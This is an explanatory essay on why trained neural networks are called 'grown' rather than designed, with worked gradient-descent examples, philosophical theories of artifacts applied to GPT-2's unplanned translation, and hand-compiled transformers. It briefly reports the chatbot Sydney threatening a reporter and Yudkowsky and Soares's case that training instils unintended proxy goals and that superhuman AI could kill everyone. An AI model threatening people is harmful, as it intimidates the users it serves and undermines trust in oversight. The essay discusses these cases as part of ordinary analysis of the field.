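# Trained neural networks as grown rather than designed artifacts

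## What people write and what training produces

Researchers who build large AI systems often say that they grow these systems more than they build them. The systems are neural networks, which are programs that turn an input (such as a sentence) into an output (such as the next word) by multiplying and adding an enormous quantity of adjustable numbers. People write the program that does the arithmetic, but a training procedure sets the numbers, which determine almost everything people care about in the result. This affects how much the makers can claim to know about a trained network and what it would mean for the network to malfunction.

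The wording comes from Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who studies the inner workings of networks. "We don't program, we don't make them, we grow them," Olah said in November 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, comparing a network's design to a scaffold and the goal of its training to the light it grows towards. In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the phrase in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, likening training to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, where people set the conditions but the exact structure that results is hard to predict and explain. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the same contrast a premise of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The book's online companion has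 a chapter on the contrast, *Grown, Not Crafted*. A day after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, quoted Alex Mallen of the safety organisation Redwood Research on how such models come about: "you're sort of growing it."

Engineers work this way because for many tasks they have no alternative. Olah pointed out in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021) that nobody knew how to write a program that sorts photographs by what they show, but people could train a network to do it.

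### One step of training, and many

A network's parameters, or weights, are its adjustable numbers. Its architecture is the fixed pattern of arithmetic that uses them. To train a network, engineers choose a training objective, a quantity such as the error in predicting the next word. They then run gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error.

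Consider a model with one parameter, y = wx, where x is the input, y is the output and w is the parameter, which starts at 1. The training data consist of a single example, in which the input is 2 and the correct output is 6. The model outputs 2, so the loss, measured as squared error, is (2 − 6)² = 16. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes, here 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. The minus sign means that raising w lowers the loss. The size of the step also depends on the learning rate, a number that the engineer picks. At a learning rate of 0.1, w moves to 1 + 0.1 × 16 = 2.6. The model now outputs 5.2, and the loss is (5.2 − 6)² = 0.64. A second step takes w to 2.92 and the loss to about 0.026, and later steps bring w closer to 3. At a learning rate of 0.3, the first step would overshoot to w = 5.8, the loss would rise to about 31, and every further step would increase it.

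If the model has a second parameter, so that y = uvx, any u and v whose product is 3 will fit the example perfectly. If both start at 1, gradient descent in small steps ends near 1.73 and 1.73. If they start at 2 and 0.5, it ends near 2.33 and 1.29. The two trained models give the same output for every input, so they score the same on the objective. Their parameters differ only because they started from different values.

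The same step, at a vastly larger scale, produces a language model. *A Full Description of an LLM*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose parameters anyone can download. Its vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has its own list of 16,384 numbers. The lists for a stretch of text pass through 126 layers. In each layer, an "attention" step lets the numbers for one token draw on those for earlier tokens, so that the words before "right" can help settle whether it means a direction or a correct answer. Another step then transforms each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so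 it is 1.39 if that probability was 25 percent and 0.69 if it was 50 percent.

Llama's 405 billion parameters started as random numbers. Gradient descent adjusted them over 15.6 trillion tokens of text, which took about 38 septillion computations (38 followed by 24 zeros). Yudkowsky and Soares print the first few dozen numbers for the word "right", beginning with about −0.0009 and 0.0109, and add that nobody knows what they mean.

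A pretrained model continues text. Post-training turns it into one that follows instructions. Developers train it further on examples, people's ratings of its answers, written principles, or problems whose solutions they can check. People may write the examples and principles, but gradient descent still changes the parameters.

People choose the architecture, the data, the objective, the schedule (how large the steps are, how many examples go into each, when to stop) and the material for post-training. Nobody writes the final parameters or the procedures they carry out, such as whatever picks one sense of "right" based on the neighbouring words. People may not understand why their own design choices work, either. Llama's layers use a formula called SwiGLU, which researchers found by training networks with many variants and seeing which worked best. They offered no explanation and credited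 its success to "divine benevolence".

### Origin, control and knowledge

People who say a network is grown can mean at least three things: that nobody wrote its parameters or procedures, that its makers cannot directly choose what it will do, or that its makers cannot explain how it does what it does. Amodei's comparison with a plant covers all three, which makes it easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

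The one-parameter model shows that the origin claim can be true of a model that people understand and can edit by hand. Gradient descent set w, but anyone can see that it multiplies by about three, and anyone can type in a different value. People can also design something without understanding why it works. A forum comment under *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* groups trained networks with plant cultivars and most pharmaceutical drugs, as engineered things whose behaviour has no straightforward explanation, and puts planes and bridges in another class. A drug can still be designed, since a chemist can choose its molecule atom by atom without being able to say why it relieves pain.

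The claim about origin is the most secure of the three because it describes the training procedure. The companies that train these models state it in nearly the same terms. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge." Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies models acquire in training arrive "inscrutable to us", which adds a claim about knowledge.

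Developers' control over a trained network is a matter of degree. In Mounk's interview *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares recalls the chatbot Sydney threatening a reporter. With ordinary software, a programmer could look for the line of code responsible and change it, but Sydney had no such line. Training changes behaviour only indirectly and imprecisely. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that gradient descent strengthens whatever scores well on the measures in use, which may not be what the programmer wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the process to natural selection. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, look at the results, devise clever tests and make changes. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* makes a similar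 correction by replacing nature with a breeder. The objection seems right but incomplete. Developers can shape a network's behaviour substantially without being able to read its parameters, much as breeders shaped animals before anyone knew about genes. But they can select only on what they test, and Sydney's makers presumably did not want it to threaten anyone.

The disputed claim is about how well people understand trained networks, and the answer has been changing. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard uses the example of a tomato plant in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025). You plant the seed, water it and weed around it, "but how on earth does that tomato plant work?" Yudkowsky and Soares contrast trained networks with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have said what every number in it meant and roughly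 what would happen if they changed it. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they estimate that research on trained networks has reached less than a thousandth of that understanding. They concede that they did not calculate the figure, and they describe the field as of around the start of 2025.

The same page also describes a counterexample, in which people gained some knowledge of a network that nobody had written and a little control over it. Asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, language models of the time would answer 9.11. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce looked inside a small Llama model as it made this mistake and found strong activity in places associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. In dates and verse numbers, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity tied to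 dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky and Soares applauded the demonstration but noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program.

People can overstate either how much or how little is known about the insides of neural networks. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the opacity of AI models. Neel Nanda, who leads work on the insides of networks at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any researcher in the field should have known this was false, and a partner at the firm later admitted that it was. By October 2026 Nanda was disagreeing with a much better-informed opponent, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Cammarata now considers most individual neurons (a network's small computing units) readable. If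 he is right, the claim that people don't understand trained networks will have to be narrowed, but the networks will still have been grown rather than designed.

### What the comparison leaves unexplained

The cognitive scientist Sean Trott has used the growth metaphor and has mixed feelings about it. *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* begins with how much people know about language models. They know a model's objective and how each error changes its parameters. When the developer publishes the parameters, anyone can read them all and follow the arithmetic from input to prediction.

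According to Trott, "we don't understand how it works" usually means one of two things. The first is that models can do things nobody explicitly trained them to do. A model trained to predict words makes predictions that are sensitive to grammar, to the plausibility of events, and even to what a character in a story knows, and there is no good theory of which abilities to expect or why. The second is that people can say in general terms what a component is for and state its exact arithmetic for a given input, but they cannot say which behaviours it contributes to without experiments.

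Trott illustrates both with an imaginary machine of cogs and levers. Its builders adjust it until it emits the right pattern of exhaust fumes for each input, and are surprised to find that it has also begun to drive forwards and backwards in ways that suit the input. They don't know why that happened or which cogs do the steering. The machine has no living or hidden parts, so what is puzzling about it does not depend on biology.

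People also understand dark matter and anaesthesia poorly, so poor understanding alone does not explain why models are described as grown. Trott suggests that "grow" is apt because it describes both what a farmer does to wheat and what the wheat does. The word implies a limited human role, like that of a gardener who sets the soil, water and light but does not direct the growth itself. However, Trott objects that the metaphor does not convey what people fail to understand, or why. He thinks it is better to say plainly that engineers know what they train a model to do and how they train it, but often not why it ends up doing other things, or how it does them.

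This complaint is fair and could go further. A gardener cannot inspect every molecule of a tomato plant, whereas all of Llama's parameters are available to read, so the difficulty is in interpreting them. Olah also reports finding the same elements, such as curve detectors, in every vision network one looks at, whereas the growth metaphor suggests that no two specimens come out alike. The metaphor doesn't help predict which features will vary from one training run to the next and which will recur.

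### Whether a trained network is an artifact

On a loose definition the question hardly arises. Ruby (2026), in *AI is a technology like wheat and horses*, counts as technology anything that people have designed or shaped to suit their needs, so that a dog qualifies and a wolf does not. Philosophers have usually asked for more. On the standard definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* cites from Risto Hilpinen, artifacts are objects that someone makes intentionally in order to accomplish some purpose. An object has to meet three conditions:

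- Someone produced it intentionally. This rules out by-products such as the shavings from wood carving, as well as salamanders and stars.
- Producing it involved modifying some material. A stick that you pick up and throw for a dog does not count.
- The maker had a purpose for it. If you tear up a sheet of paper for no particular reason before throwing it away, the scraps are not artifacts, even though you tore them intentionally.

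Llama meets the condition about material without much strain. Gradient descent turned one set of stored numbers into a very different set, and philosophers already list software among the candidates for artifacts. It meets the condition about purpose too, since Meta wanted a model that people could use. (Which of a developer's purposes should count is a harder matter, and it comes to a head when a model misbehaves.)

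The requirement of intentional production is difficult to apply to trained networks. Meta set out to make a language model and made one, so the network as a whole seems to meet the requirement. Its internal procedures do not obviously meet it, because nobody intended those particular procedures or knew what they would be. Hilpinen classifies modified but unintended by-products, such as sawdust, as residue, and Trott likewise describes the abilities nobody trained for as a by-product of training. But a carpenter can discard the sawdust and keep the chair, while a trained network would be useless without its unintended procedures. The older idea behind the definition fits even less well. For Aristotle, a thing made by craft originates in the form the craftsperson has in mind, and no one at Meta had in mind the form that gradient descent arrived at.

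Intention can also come after a thing is made. People walking from the kitchen to the vegetable garden may wear a path without meaning to, and it can be identical to one made on purpose by the same walking. Beth Preston, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, asks whether noticing such a path and approving of it would be enough to make it an artifact. Developers can be in a similar position when they test a finished network, discover an ability they never planned, and decide to sell it. Philosophers who have tried to refine the standard definition disagree about how much of the finished thing a maker's intention has to cover.

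## Unplanned translation in GPT-2 and intention-based theories of artifacts

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could translate a little between French and English, even though its developers had removed non-English pages from its training data. This surprised them, which makes GPT-2 a useful test for theories in which a maker's intentions determine what kind of thing an artifact is.

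OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters, "trained simply to predict the next word". Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that they collected the training text from web pages linked on Reddit. They kept only links that had earned at least three points from other users, a rough sign that someone had found the page worth reading. After removing duplicates and cleaning up the text, they had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes. They had filtered out pages that were not in English, and a language detector later found only 10 megabytes of French, about one part in four thousand. Earlier researchers who trained translation systems without paired sentences had commonly used about 500 times as much French. Some of the remaining French was in English pages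 that explained it, as when a speaker complains about the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum".

The researchers tested translation by giving GPT-2 some English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French translation. They then added a new English sentence and an equals sign, and took the first sentence the model produced as its answer. They scored the answers with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one. From English to French, GPT-2 scored 5, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary. From French to English, where its strong command of English helped, it scored 11.5. This beat several earlier systems that had also learned without paired sentences, but the best such system scored 33.5. Today's leading language models translate between widely spoken languages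 well enough that many people use them instead of dedicated translation software.

Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough language model would begin to perform the tasks that appear in its text, because doing so helps with prediction. A model that can translate a French phrase, for example, has a better chance of predicting the words after "which means". They gave translation as an example of a task that people can specify in plain text, and they knew of an earlier model that had learned to translate names while training to write Wikipedia articles. They wanted GPT-2 to pick up many tasks, and they deliberately tested it for translation. But they did not expect it to translate, because they had filtered non-English web pages out of its training data, and they called the result "surprising to us".

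### What a maker has to intend

In *Artifacts and Mind-Dependence*, Juvshik (2021) defends the intention-dependence of artifacts, a thesis that many philosophers of artifacts take for granted. According to this thesis, a thing is an artifact of kind K only if someone intended to make a K and succeeded, with that thing as the result. A carpenter who makes a chair, for example, must intend to make a chair, not just to make something. The thesis states only a necessary condition, since people also do many things intentionally that produce no artifact.

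Several philosophers set a stricter condition. Risto Hilpinen, whose definition of artifacts is the standard one, holds that a genuine artifact must have a number of properties that its maker intended. The psychologist Paul Bloom gives the example of someone who intends to make a chair and pushes some dirt into a little pile. That person has not made a chair, and Juvshik suggests this is partly because they don't seem to know what chairs are.

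Amie Thomasson turns this into a condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her condition is that the maker of a K must have a substantive concept of what Ks are that largely matches that of any earlier makers. The maker must also intend to realise this concept by giving the object the features that matter for being a K, and must largely succeed. Lynne Rudder Baker's requirements are similar. To make a stop sign, someone must understand what stop signs are for, know how to construct one, intend to construct one for that purpose, and do so reasonably well.

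For Randall Dipert, a stone that someone picks up and uses for hammering is an "instrument", and a stone that someone has shaped for hammering is a "tool". An artifact proper is a tool whose maker also intends other people to recognise it as a tool, such as a claw hammer of the usual shape.

GPT-2 passes all these tests as a language model. Its makers had the same concept of a language model as earlier researchers, and they imposed the relevant features through the architecture, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and the training objective. They succeeded, since GPT-2 beat the best published results on seven of eight language-modelling datasets without training on them. They also published a description of it so that other people would recognise what it was. One could object that they did not know how to construct a language model in Baker's sense, only how to run a procedure that yields one,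 but that standard would also exclude much of what cooks make.

As a translator, GPT-2 fails the same tests. Radford and colleagues knew what a translator is, but they did nothing to give GPT-2 the features of one, and their filtering worked against translation. When they tested it on translation, they used it as something like what Dipert calls an instrument, a thing people use for a purpose they did not shape it for. Bloom suggests that people tend to infer an intentional maker when they see a complex object. Someone who watched GPT-2 turn a French sentence into English might well wrongly infer that its developers had built it to translate.

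The model's inner procedures fail Thomasson's condition because nobody had a concept of them. A defender of these theories can reply that a language model doesn't need any particular procedure, just as a chair doesn't need any particular joint. That seems right, and it means the model as a whole still counts as an artifact, but it doesn't account for the procedures or whatever they turn out to be able to do.

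### Factories and acorns

Juvshik considers several kinds of case in which an artifact seems to come about without the right intention, including automated production. In a frozen yogurt factory, machines make the yogurt and people do little beyond loading and shipping. Juvshik answers that the people who set up the factory did so in order to make frozen yogurt, so their intention reaches the yogurt indirectly. The same answer works for GPT-2 as a language model, because its developers used gradient descent to produce a language model and both foresaw and wanted that result.

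This answer is much harder to extend to translation. The factory's owners can say what it will produce, whereas Radford and colleagues had only a general hope that their model would learn tasks from its text. If that hope counted as an indirect intention to make a French translator, developers would have intended every welcome ability that appeared in a model, and the thesis would exclude very little.

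Factories also complicate the question of who the maker is. In an example from Hilary Kornblith, a worker named Harry assembles carabiners without knowing what they are for. Juvshik replies that "maker" can mean the person who designed a thing, the person who assembled it, or the person who guided the assembly according to the design. Harry only assembles, and the intention that counts is the designer's. Juvshik can appeal to a designer who knew about carabiners, but a particular procedure inside GPT-2 has no such designer.

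In Juvshik's view, if you plant an acorn on purpose, your intention is one of the causes of the oak, but it is not part of what makes the tree an oak. A carpenter's intention to make a chair, however, is part of what makes the result a chair. This distinction is awkward for anyone who likens training to growing a plant, as Amodei does, because if the comparison held completely, a trained network would be no more an artifact than an oak is.

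The comparison with an oak only partly holds, though. An acorn already contains what makes it grow into an oak instead of a birch, and the person who plants it cannot change that. GPT-2's random starting parameters became a language model because of the text and the objective that people had chosen. So there is a good case for grouping GPT-2, as a language model, with the chair. Its internal procedures look more like the oak's branches. The developers helped to cause them, but it is hard to see how anyone's intention made them the procedures they are.

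Juvshik's closest example to GPT-2 is in a footnote, about a machine-learning algorithm that teaches itself to make frozen yogurt but is not sophisticated enough to count as a person. Whether such an algorithm has intentions depends on one's theory of mind. Juvshik leaves that open and suggests two ways to treat what the algorithm makes. Perhaps it is not frozen yogurt until someone adopts it as frozen yogurt. Or perhaps the programmer is like an inventor who works by trial and error, using "a sort of chancy process to produce artifacts".

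Since GPT-2 is the product of a learning procedure, either treatment could apply to it. Trial and error fairly describes how Radford and colleagues arrived at a good language model. They trained four models of different sizes, adjusted the learning rate of each by hand, and checked the results on held-out text. An inventor who works this way has a standard for success and keeps trying until something meets it. The researchers had such a standard for predicting text, but they do not report adjusting anything to improve translation, which they measured only as a test of the trained model. Juvshik's remaining option for translation is therefore that someone later adopts the model as a translator.

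### Post-it notes, bread and gunpowder

Philosophers call this appropriation. Juvshik uses it to explain inventions that seem accidental, such as Post-it adhesive. Spencer Silver was trying to make a strong industrial adhesive and ended up with a weak one that people could stick down and peel off again. About ten years later, Art Fry thought of putting it on the back of pieces of paper. Juvshik says that Silver's product became Post-it adhesive only when Fry formed the intention to use it that way, so there was a relevant intention, formed about a decade after Silver made the product.

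Appropriation takes more than the noticing and approving that Preston asked about in the case of the garden path. To appropriate a piece of driftwood as a wine rack, someone has to take it home, use it as one, and intend to keep using it that way. Using a coffee mug as a paperweight once does not make it a paperweight. Often other people have to accept the new use as well. The object must also be able to do the job acceptably, so nobody can appropriate a tree branch as a combustion engine.

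By these standards, GPT-2 probably never became a translator. Its developers tried it on a translation test set and reported the score, which is closer to the coffee mug case than to the driftwood case. They also judged that its performance on tasks it had not been specifically trained for was "still far from use-able". OpenAI listed translation among the things people might one day build with systems like GPT-2, and people have since done so with later models. A current chatbot that millions of people use for translation easily meets Juvshik's conditions, whatever its developers intended.

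However, Silver's adhesive already peeled off cleanly before Fry intended to use it. In the same way, a later decision to use a model for translation can explain why people now call it a translator, but the model could already translate. Appropriation is a theory of how things acquire a status, so it does not explain where an unplanned ability came from.

Dominic McIver Lopes offers an alternative that does not require a later intention. On Lopes's definitions, people make something accidentally when they try to make one thing, fail, and in failing make another. A baker whose loaf comes out as hard as a rock has accidentally made a doorstop. People make something incidentally when they make what they intended and, in doing so, also make something they did not intend. Chinese inventors made black powder for fireworks and incidentally made gunpowder. GPT-2 succeeded as a language model, so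 accidental making does not apply. Incidental making fits it well, because in making a language model, Radford and colleagues also made a bad translator.

Juvshik objects that Lopes has the timing wrong. Most ruined loaves never become doorstops, and a ruined loaf is not yet a doorstop when it comes out of the oven. If all intelligent life had died out just after someone invented black powder, it would be strange to say that gunpowder had existed, because gunpowder depends on guns. Lopes's definitions also cannot handle Juvshik's example of clumsy Sophie, who knocks over some wood and a jar of glue in her garage, which happen to stick together in the shape of a chair. She was not trying to make anything, so she neither failed nor succeeded in making something else.

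The objection about timing applies to trained networks, but Sophie's case does not, since their developers are always trying to make something. Suppose OpenAI had deleted GPT-2 before anyone tried it on French. Lopes could say that the company had briefly owned a translator, and Juvshik would deny it, but they could agree that the model would have turned some French sentences into rough English if asked. Their disagreement is about when something counts as a translator. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release has more reason to care about what it would do if asked than whether it counts as a translator. Lopes's notion of incidental making at least allows for a product that does more than its makers intended.

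Intention-based theories can give too little guidance when nobody foresaw what a network would do, and they may also count too many things as artifacts. Solís (2025), in *Artifacts’ Intention-Essentialism and The Production of Negative and Queer Objects*, points out that they usually let the first maker of a new kind decide what counts as a member, and let people make new objects out of unmodified material. Together, these claims allow for very odd objects, such as Simon Evnine's "not-thair", which exists whenever someone ignores material that could have become a chair. Evnine meant it as a problem for Thomasson, but Solís argues that it is equally a problem for Baker and for Evnine's own theory. The same problem arises for software. If it were enough to intend a new kind and have something that can serve its purpose, a company could create a new artifact every morning by announcing a new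 kind of product, without changing its model's parameters.

### Copying, acceptance and broad categories

Crawford Elder's account of artifacts makes almost no use of the maker's intention. Elder's "copied kinds" are groups of things that share a distinctive shape or make-up, a function, and a usual setting, because some mechanism keeps copying the ones that perform well. Cats' whiskers and floor lamps are both copied kinds. People's intentions play a part in copying lamps, but Elder thinks the history of copying shapes what the artisan does, whereas other philosophers would say the reverse. An acknowledged weakness of the account is that some familiar artifacts, such as neckties, do not seem to be copied kinds.

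Language models fit Elder's account quite well. GPT-2 largely kept the architecture of its predecessor, GPT, and OpenAI called it a "direct scale-up". Developers have kept copying the general design because it works. No one had copied GPT-2's predecessors for their ability to translate, so on Elder's account translation was not part of what GPT-2 was for. But if developers have since kept the design partly because the resulting models translate well, translation may have become part of what language models are for without anyone deciding that it should.

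Elder's account is less helpful for a network's inner parts. Unless developers start from an existing model, each training run begins with fresh random numbers, and only the training recipe passes from one model to the next. Olah's curve detectors recur across vision networks as reliably as whiskers do across cats, but they aren't copied from one network to another, as whiskers must be to count as a kind on Elder's account.

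Juvshik has since given up the claim that a maker's successful intention is always necessary. In *On the Social Nature of Artifacts*, Juvshik argues that a thing can belong to an artifact kind because its maker intended it to, or because a social group accepts it as a member of that kind, and that often both are true. Juvshik takes an example from Marcel Scheele. The figure-eight, a metal device, was designed for abseiling (going down a rope), but climbers also began to use it for belaying (protecting a partner). It is slightly less safe for belaying, and some climbers object, but most just do what other climbers do. According to Scheele, this is enough to make it a belaying device.

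The figure-eight is perhaps the closest everyday parallel to a language model that people use for translation. Its makers intended it for one job, its physical properties also suited it to another, and users established that second use while experts were still arguing about the risks. GPT-2 had no such users when it appeared. OpenAI feared that people would misuse the full model and at first released only a much smaller version, so no community could have accepted GPT-2 as a translator or as anything else. The same applies to abilities in any unreleased model, whether or not the developer has discovered them.

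Another response is to give intention a smaller role. The philosopher E. J. Lowe distinguishes the broad category of artifacts from the specific kinds within it, such as clocks and chairs. One could build on this and say that intentional making puts something in the category, while other facts, such as what it can do, decide which kinds it belongs to. Juvshik mentions this possibility but assumes that there are no "bare" artifacts, which would belong to the category but to no specific kind. A person who intended only to make an artifact, of no particular kind, could not tell whether they had succeeded.

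That reply has less force against GPT-2, whose makers did have a specific target. They intended to make a language model, could check that they had made one, and then found that it also did other things. For instance, it produced rough summaries if they added "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after an article. If we separate the category of artifact from particular kinds of artifact, we can call GPT-2 an artifact because of what its makers intended, and test whether it is also a translator or a summariser. This seems the most natural approach, but it requires somebody to decide how well a thing must translate to count as a translator, and it seems awkward to set that threshold below the score of a word-by-word dictionary.

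### Recent accounts of AI systems

Much of the recent philosophical work on AI and artifacts is about what models produce. *Artifacts Without Authors* (Irmak 2024) argues that generative AI has produced a new kind of artifact, one that nobody authored. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* discusses design intention and argues that a language model's sentences can be meaningful and true or false, even though its uses of names do not connect to human chains of communication. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) examines theories that treat laws as artifacts and intention as essential to them. If those theories are right, it seems impossible to create law without intending to, which makes legal text from a generative model a hard case.

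*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) divides the systems themselves into layers, each the matter for the next. Computing infrastructure is the matter for trained models, which are the matter for the services that companies deploy. For Aristotle, matter is the side of a thing that could be otherwise. On this view, a trained network is more like a plank than a chair, because it could become part of many different things. Its unplanned abilities are among the possibilities open to whoever builds with it.

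The most detailed proposal comes from Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, who asks when two AI systems are the same and when one system survives a change. Ferrario starts from a theory by Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas. They sort artifacts into kinds by function and then compare members of a kind by how their parts work together and by the standard arrangement of those parts. An aeroplane and a rocket might both count as flying artifacts, but they work on different principles. AI systems rarely have a standard arrangement of parts, and what counts as working properly differs from one setting to another. So Ferrario replaces these comparisons with trustworthiness, and characterises an AI system by three things:

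- its "techno-function", meaning the technical job its designers intend it to do, such as predicting credit risk from financial data;
- its trustworthiness profile, a set of commitments such as keeping accuracy above 90 percent;
- its trustworthiness level, a number that sums up how well it is meeting those commitments at a given time.

Two systems are the same at a given time if they match on all three, and a system persists over time only if all three stay the same. In Ferrario's toy example, accuracy is the only commitment. The level is 1 if accuracy is at least 90 percent, 0.5 if it is between 70 and 90 percent, and 0 if it is lower. A system whose accuracy falls from 95 to 92 percent persists, but if it falls to 85 percent, the level drops to 0.5 and it is no longer the same system. Ferrario responds to the worry that systems would flicker in and out of existence by saying that people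 can define the level so that small variations do not change it.

On Ferrario's account, two parcel-sorting machines that run on different neural networks are identical if they do the same job under the same commitments at the same level, which the managers in Ferrario's example find hard to accept. The one-line models with two parameters, which reached the same outputs from different starting values, would also be interchangeable. Ferrario classifies trained models as artifacts and as parts of AI systems, but the criteria for being the same system do not include the models' parameters.

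Unplanned abilities also don't count toward a system's identity, because the techno-function is whatever the designers intended. If translation appears in neither the techno-function nor the commitments, a system could gain or lose the ability to translate French and remain the same system. This may be harmless for a parcel sorter, but it leaves out much of what users care about in a general-purpose chatbot, which people use for many jobs that nobody listed in advance.

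The issue matters in practice because the EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk system. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the law depends on judgements about whether a system is still the same one. The paper describes a hospital system that sorts emergency patients by priority. During an outbreak, its provider retrains it on new data for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how it explains its results. The provider insists that it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree. By Ferrario's criteria, the clinicians are right unless the documentation provided for these changes in advance and the measure of trustworthiness allows for the drop in performance.

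Ferrario recommends that providers state a system's intended purpose more precisely and in a testable form, including for systems that generate content. This should help with a triage system, which has a single task. But GPT-2's developers could have fully followed this recommendation by writing that its purpose was to predict the next word of English text, and a regulator reading that would have had no reason to test it on French.

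## Networks whose weights were written on purpose

GPT-2 and Llama are transformers, networks built around attention steps. Nobody wrote the procedures inside them, but people have written procedures for some much smaller transformers and worked out the parameters from those procedures. Networks made this way help to separate what is due to training from what is true of any neural network.

### From source code to weights

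*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do. A RASP program works on whole sequences. It can change each item separately, for example by adding 1 to every number. It moves information between positions with two operations that together correspond to attention. "Select" marks which positions each position should take information from, and "aggregate" averages the values found there. Weiss and colleagues could work out from a program how many layers and attention heads (attention operations that run side by side in a layer) a transformer would need, but they did not produce the weights.

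Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, supplied them with a compiler, a program that translates RASP code into the weights of a working transformer. Their main example takes a string of letters and gives, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". It has three lines:

- `is_x = (tokens == "x")` gives 1 wherever the letter is "x" and 0 elsewhere.
- `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones.
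- `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages the 1s and 0s over the selected positions.

For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

Tracr first maps how the variables depend on one another and lists the values each can take. It then turns each operation into a block of weights, using templates that Lindner and colleagues engineered by hand, and arranges the blocks in layers. It also gives every variable its own place in the list of numbers that the model keeps for each token. All 14 numbers in this list have labels, unlike the thousands in Llama's. Twelve describe the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`.

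The model's first attention layer does nothing and is there only because the architecture has to start with one. The next layer writes a 1 in the `is_x` place for each "x". The second attention layer then averages these values over the selected letters. It scores every pair of positions, using weights the compiler has set so that a selected letter scores 100 and an unselected letter scores 0. To turn scores into shares, the model raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Because e¹⁰⁰ has 44 digits, unselected letters get practically no share and the selected ones get equal shares. At "c", the selected letters are "x", "a" and "c", so the layer averages 1, 0 and 0 and writes 1/3 in the `frac_prevs` place. After one more idle layer, the model outputs the result.

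Someone can explain every weight in this model. To make it count the letter "a" instead, you change one character in the source code and recompile. Nobody typed in these weights either, but the network still qualifies as written because people chose the procedure first and the compiler derived the weights from it.

The method does not extend to anything like GPT-2. Lindner and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model, and Weiss and colleagues did not expect anyone to write a machine-translation system in RASP, because nobody can write down the procedure in any programming language.

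### The same task, written and trained

Weiss and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers on eight tasks for which they had written programs. Most of the networks were more than 99.5 percent accurate, but the attention pattern fully matched the program on only one task, counting how often each letter occurs. The network that learned to reverse a string had one head that matched the program and another that seemed to compute the string's length differently. Sorting still worked after the researchers removed a layer that their program needed. The smaller network apparently used the limited alphabet to sort by counting each letter, which their general-purpose program did not do.

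Even a little training can change a written procedure. Tracr's models use more space than they need, so Lindner and colleagues tried to compress them. They froze the compiled weights and used gradient descent to train a single matrix that shortened each token's list of numbers. The letter-counting model worked about as well with 6 numbers per token as with 14. A compressed sorting model was also almost perfectly accurate, but it no longer followed its source code exactly. The original recorded each item's target position by switching on one of several slots, while the compressed version seemed to record it as the size of a single number.

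Sometimes training and writing lead to nearly the same place. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, derived a formula for the weights of a two-layer network (not a transformer) that adds numbers on a clock face with p hours. With 97 hours, 60 + 50 makes 13. Given the numbers n and m, the k-th unit in the first layer computes

cos(2πkn/p + a) + cos(2πkm/p + b)

and squares the result. Squaring a sum of two cosines produces several terms, one of which is cos(2πk(n + m)/p + a + b), so the sum n + m now appears inside a cosine. The second layer compares this with each possible answer q. If its weights are cosines with a shift of a + b, each unit contributes a term proportional to cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p). For the right answer, all these cosines equal 1 and reinforce one another. For a wrong answer they cancel. The unwanted terms from the squaring also roughly cancel, because Gromov picks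 a and b at random for each unit. So even in this written network, a person specified the pattern and left many of the individual numbers to chance.

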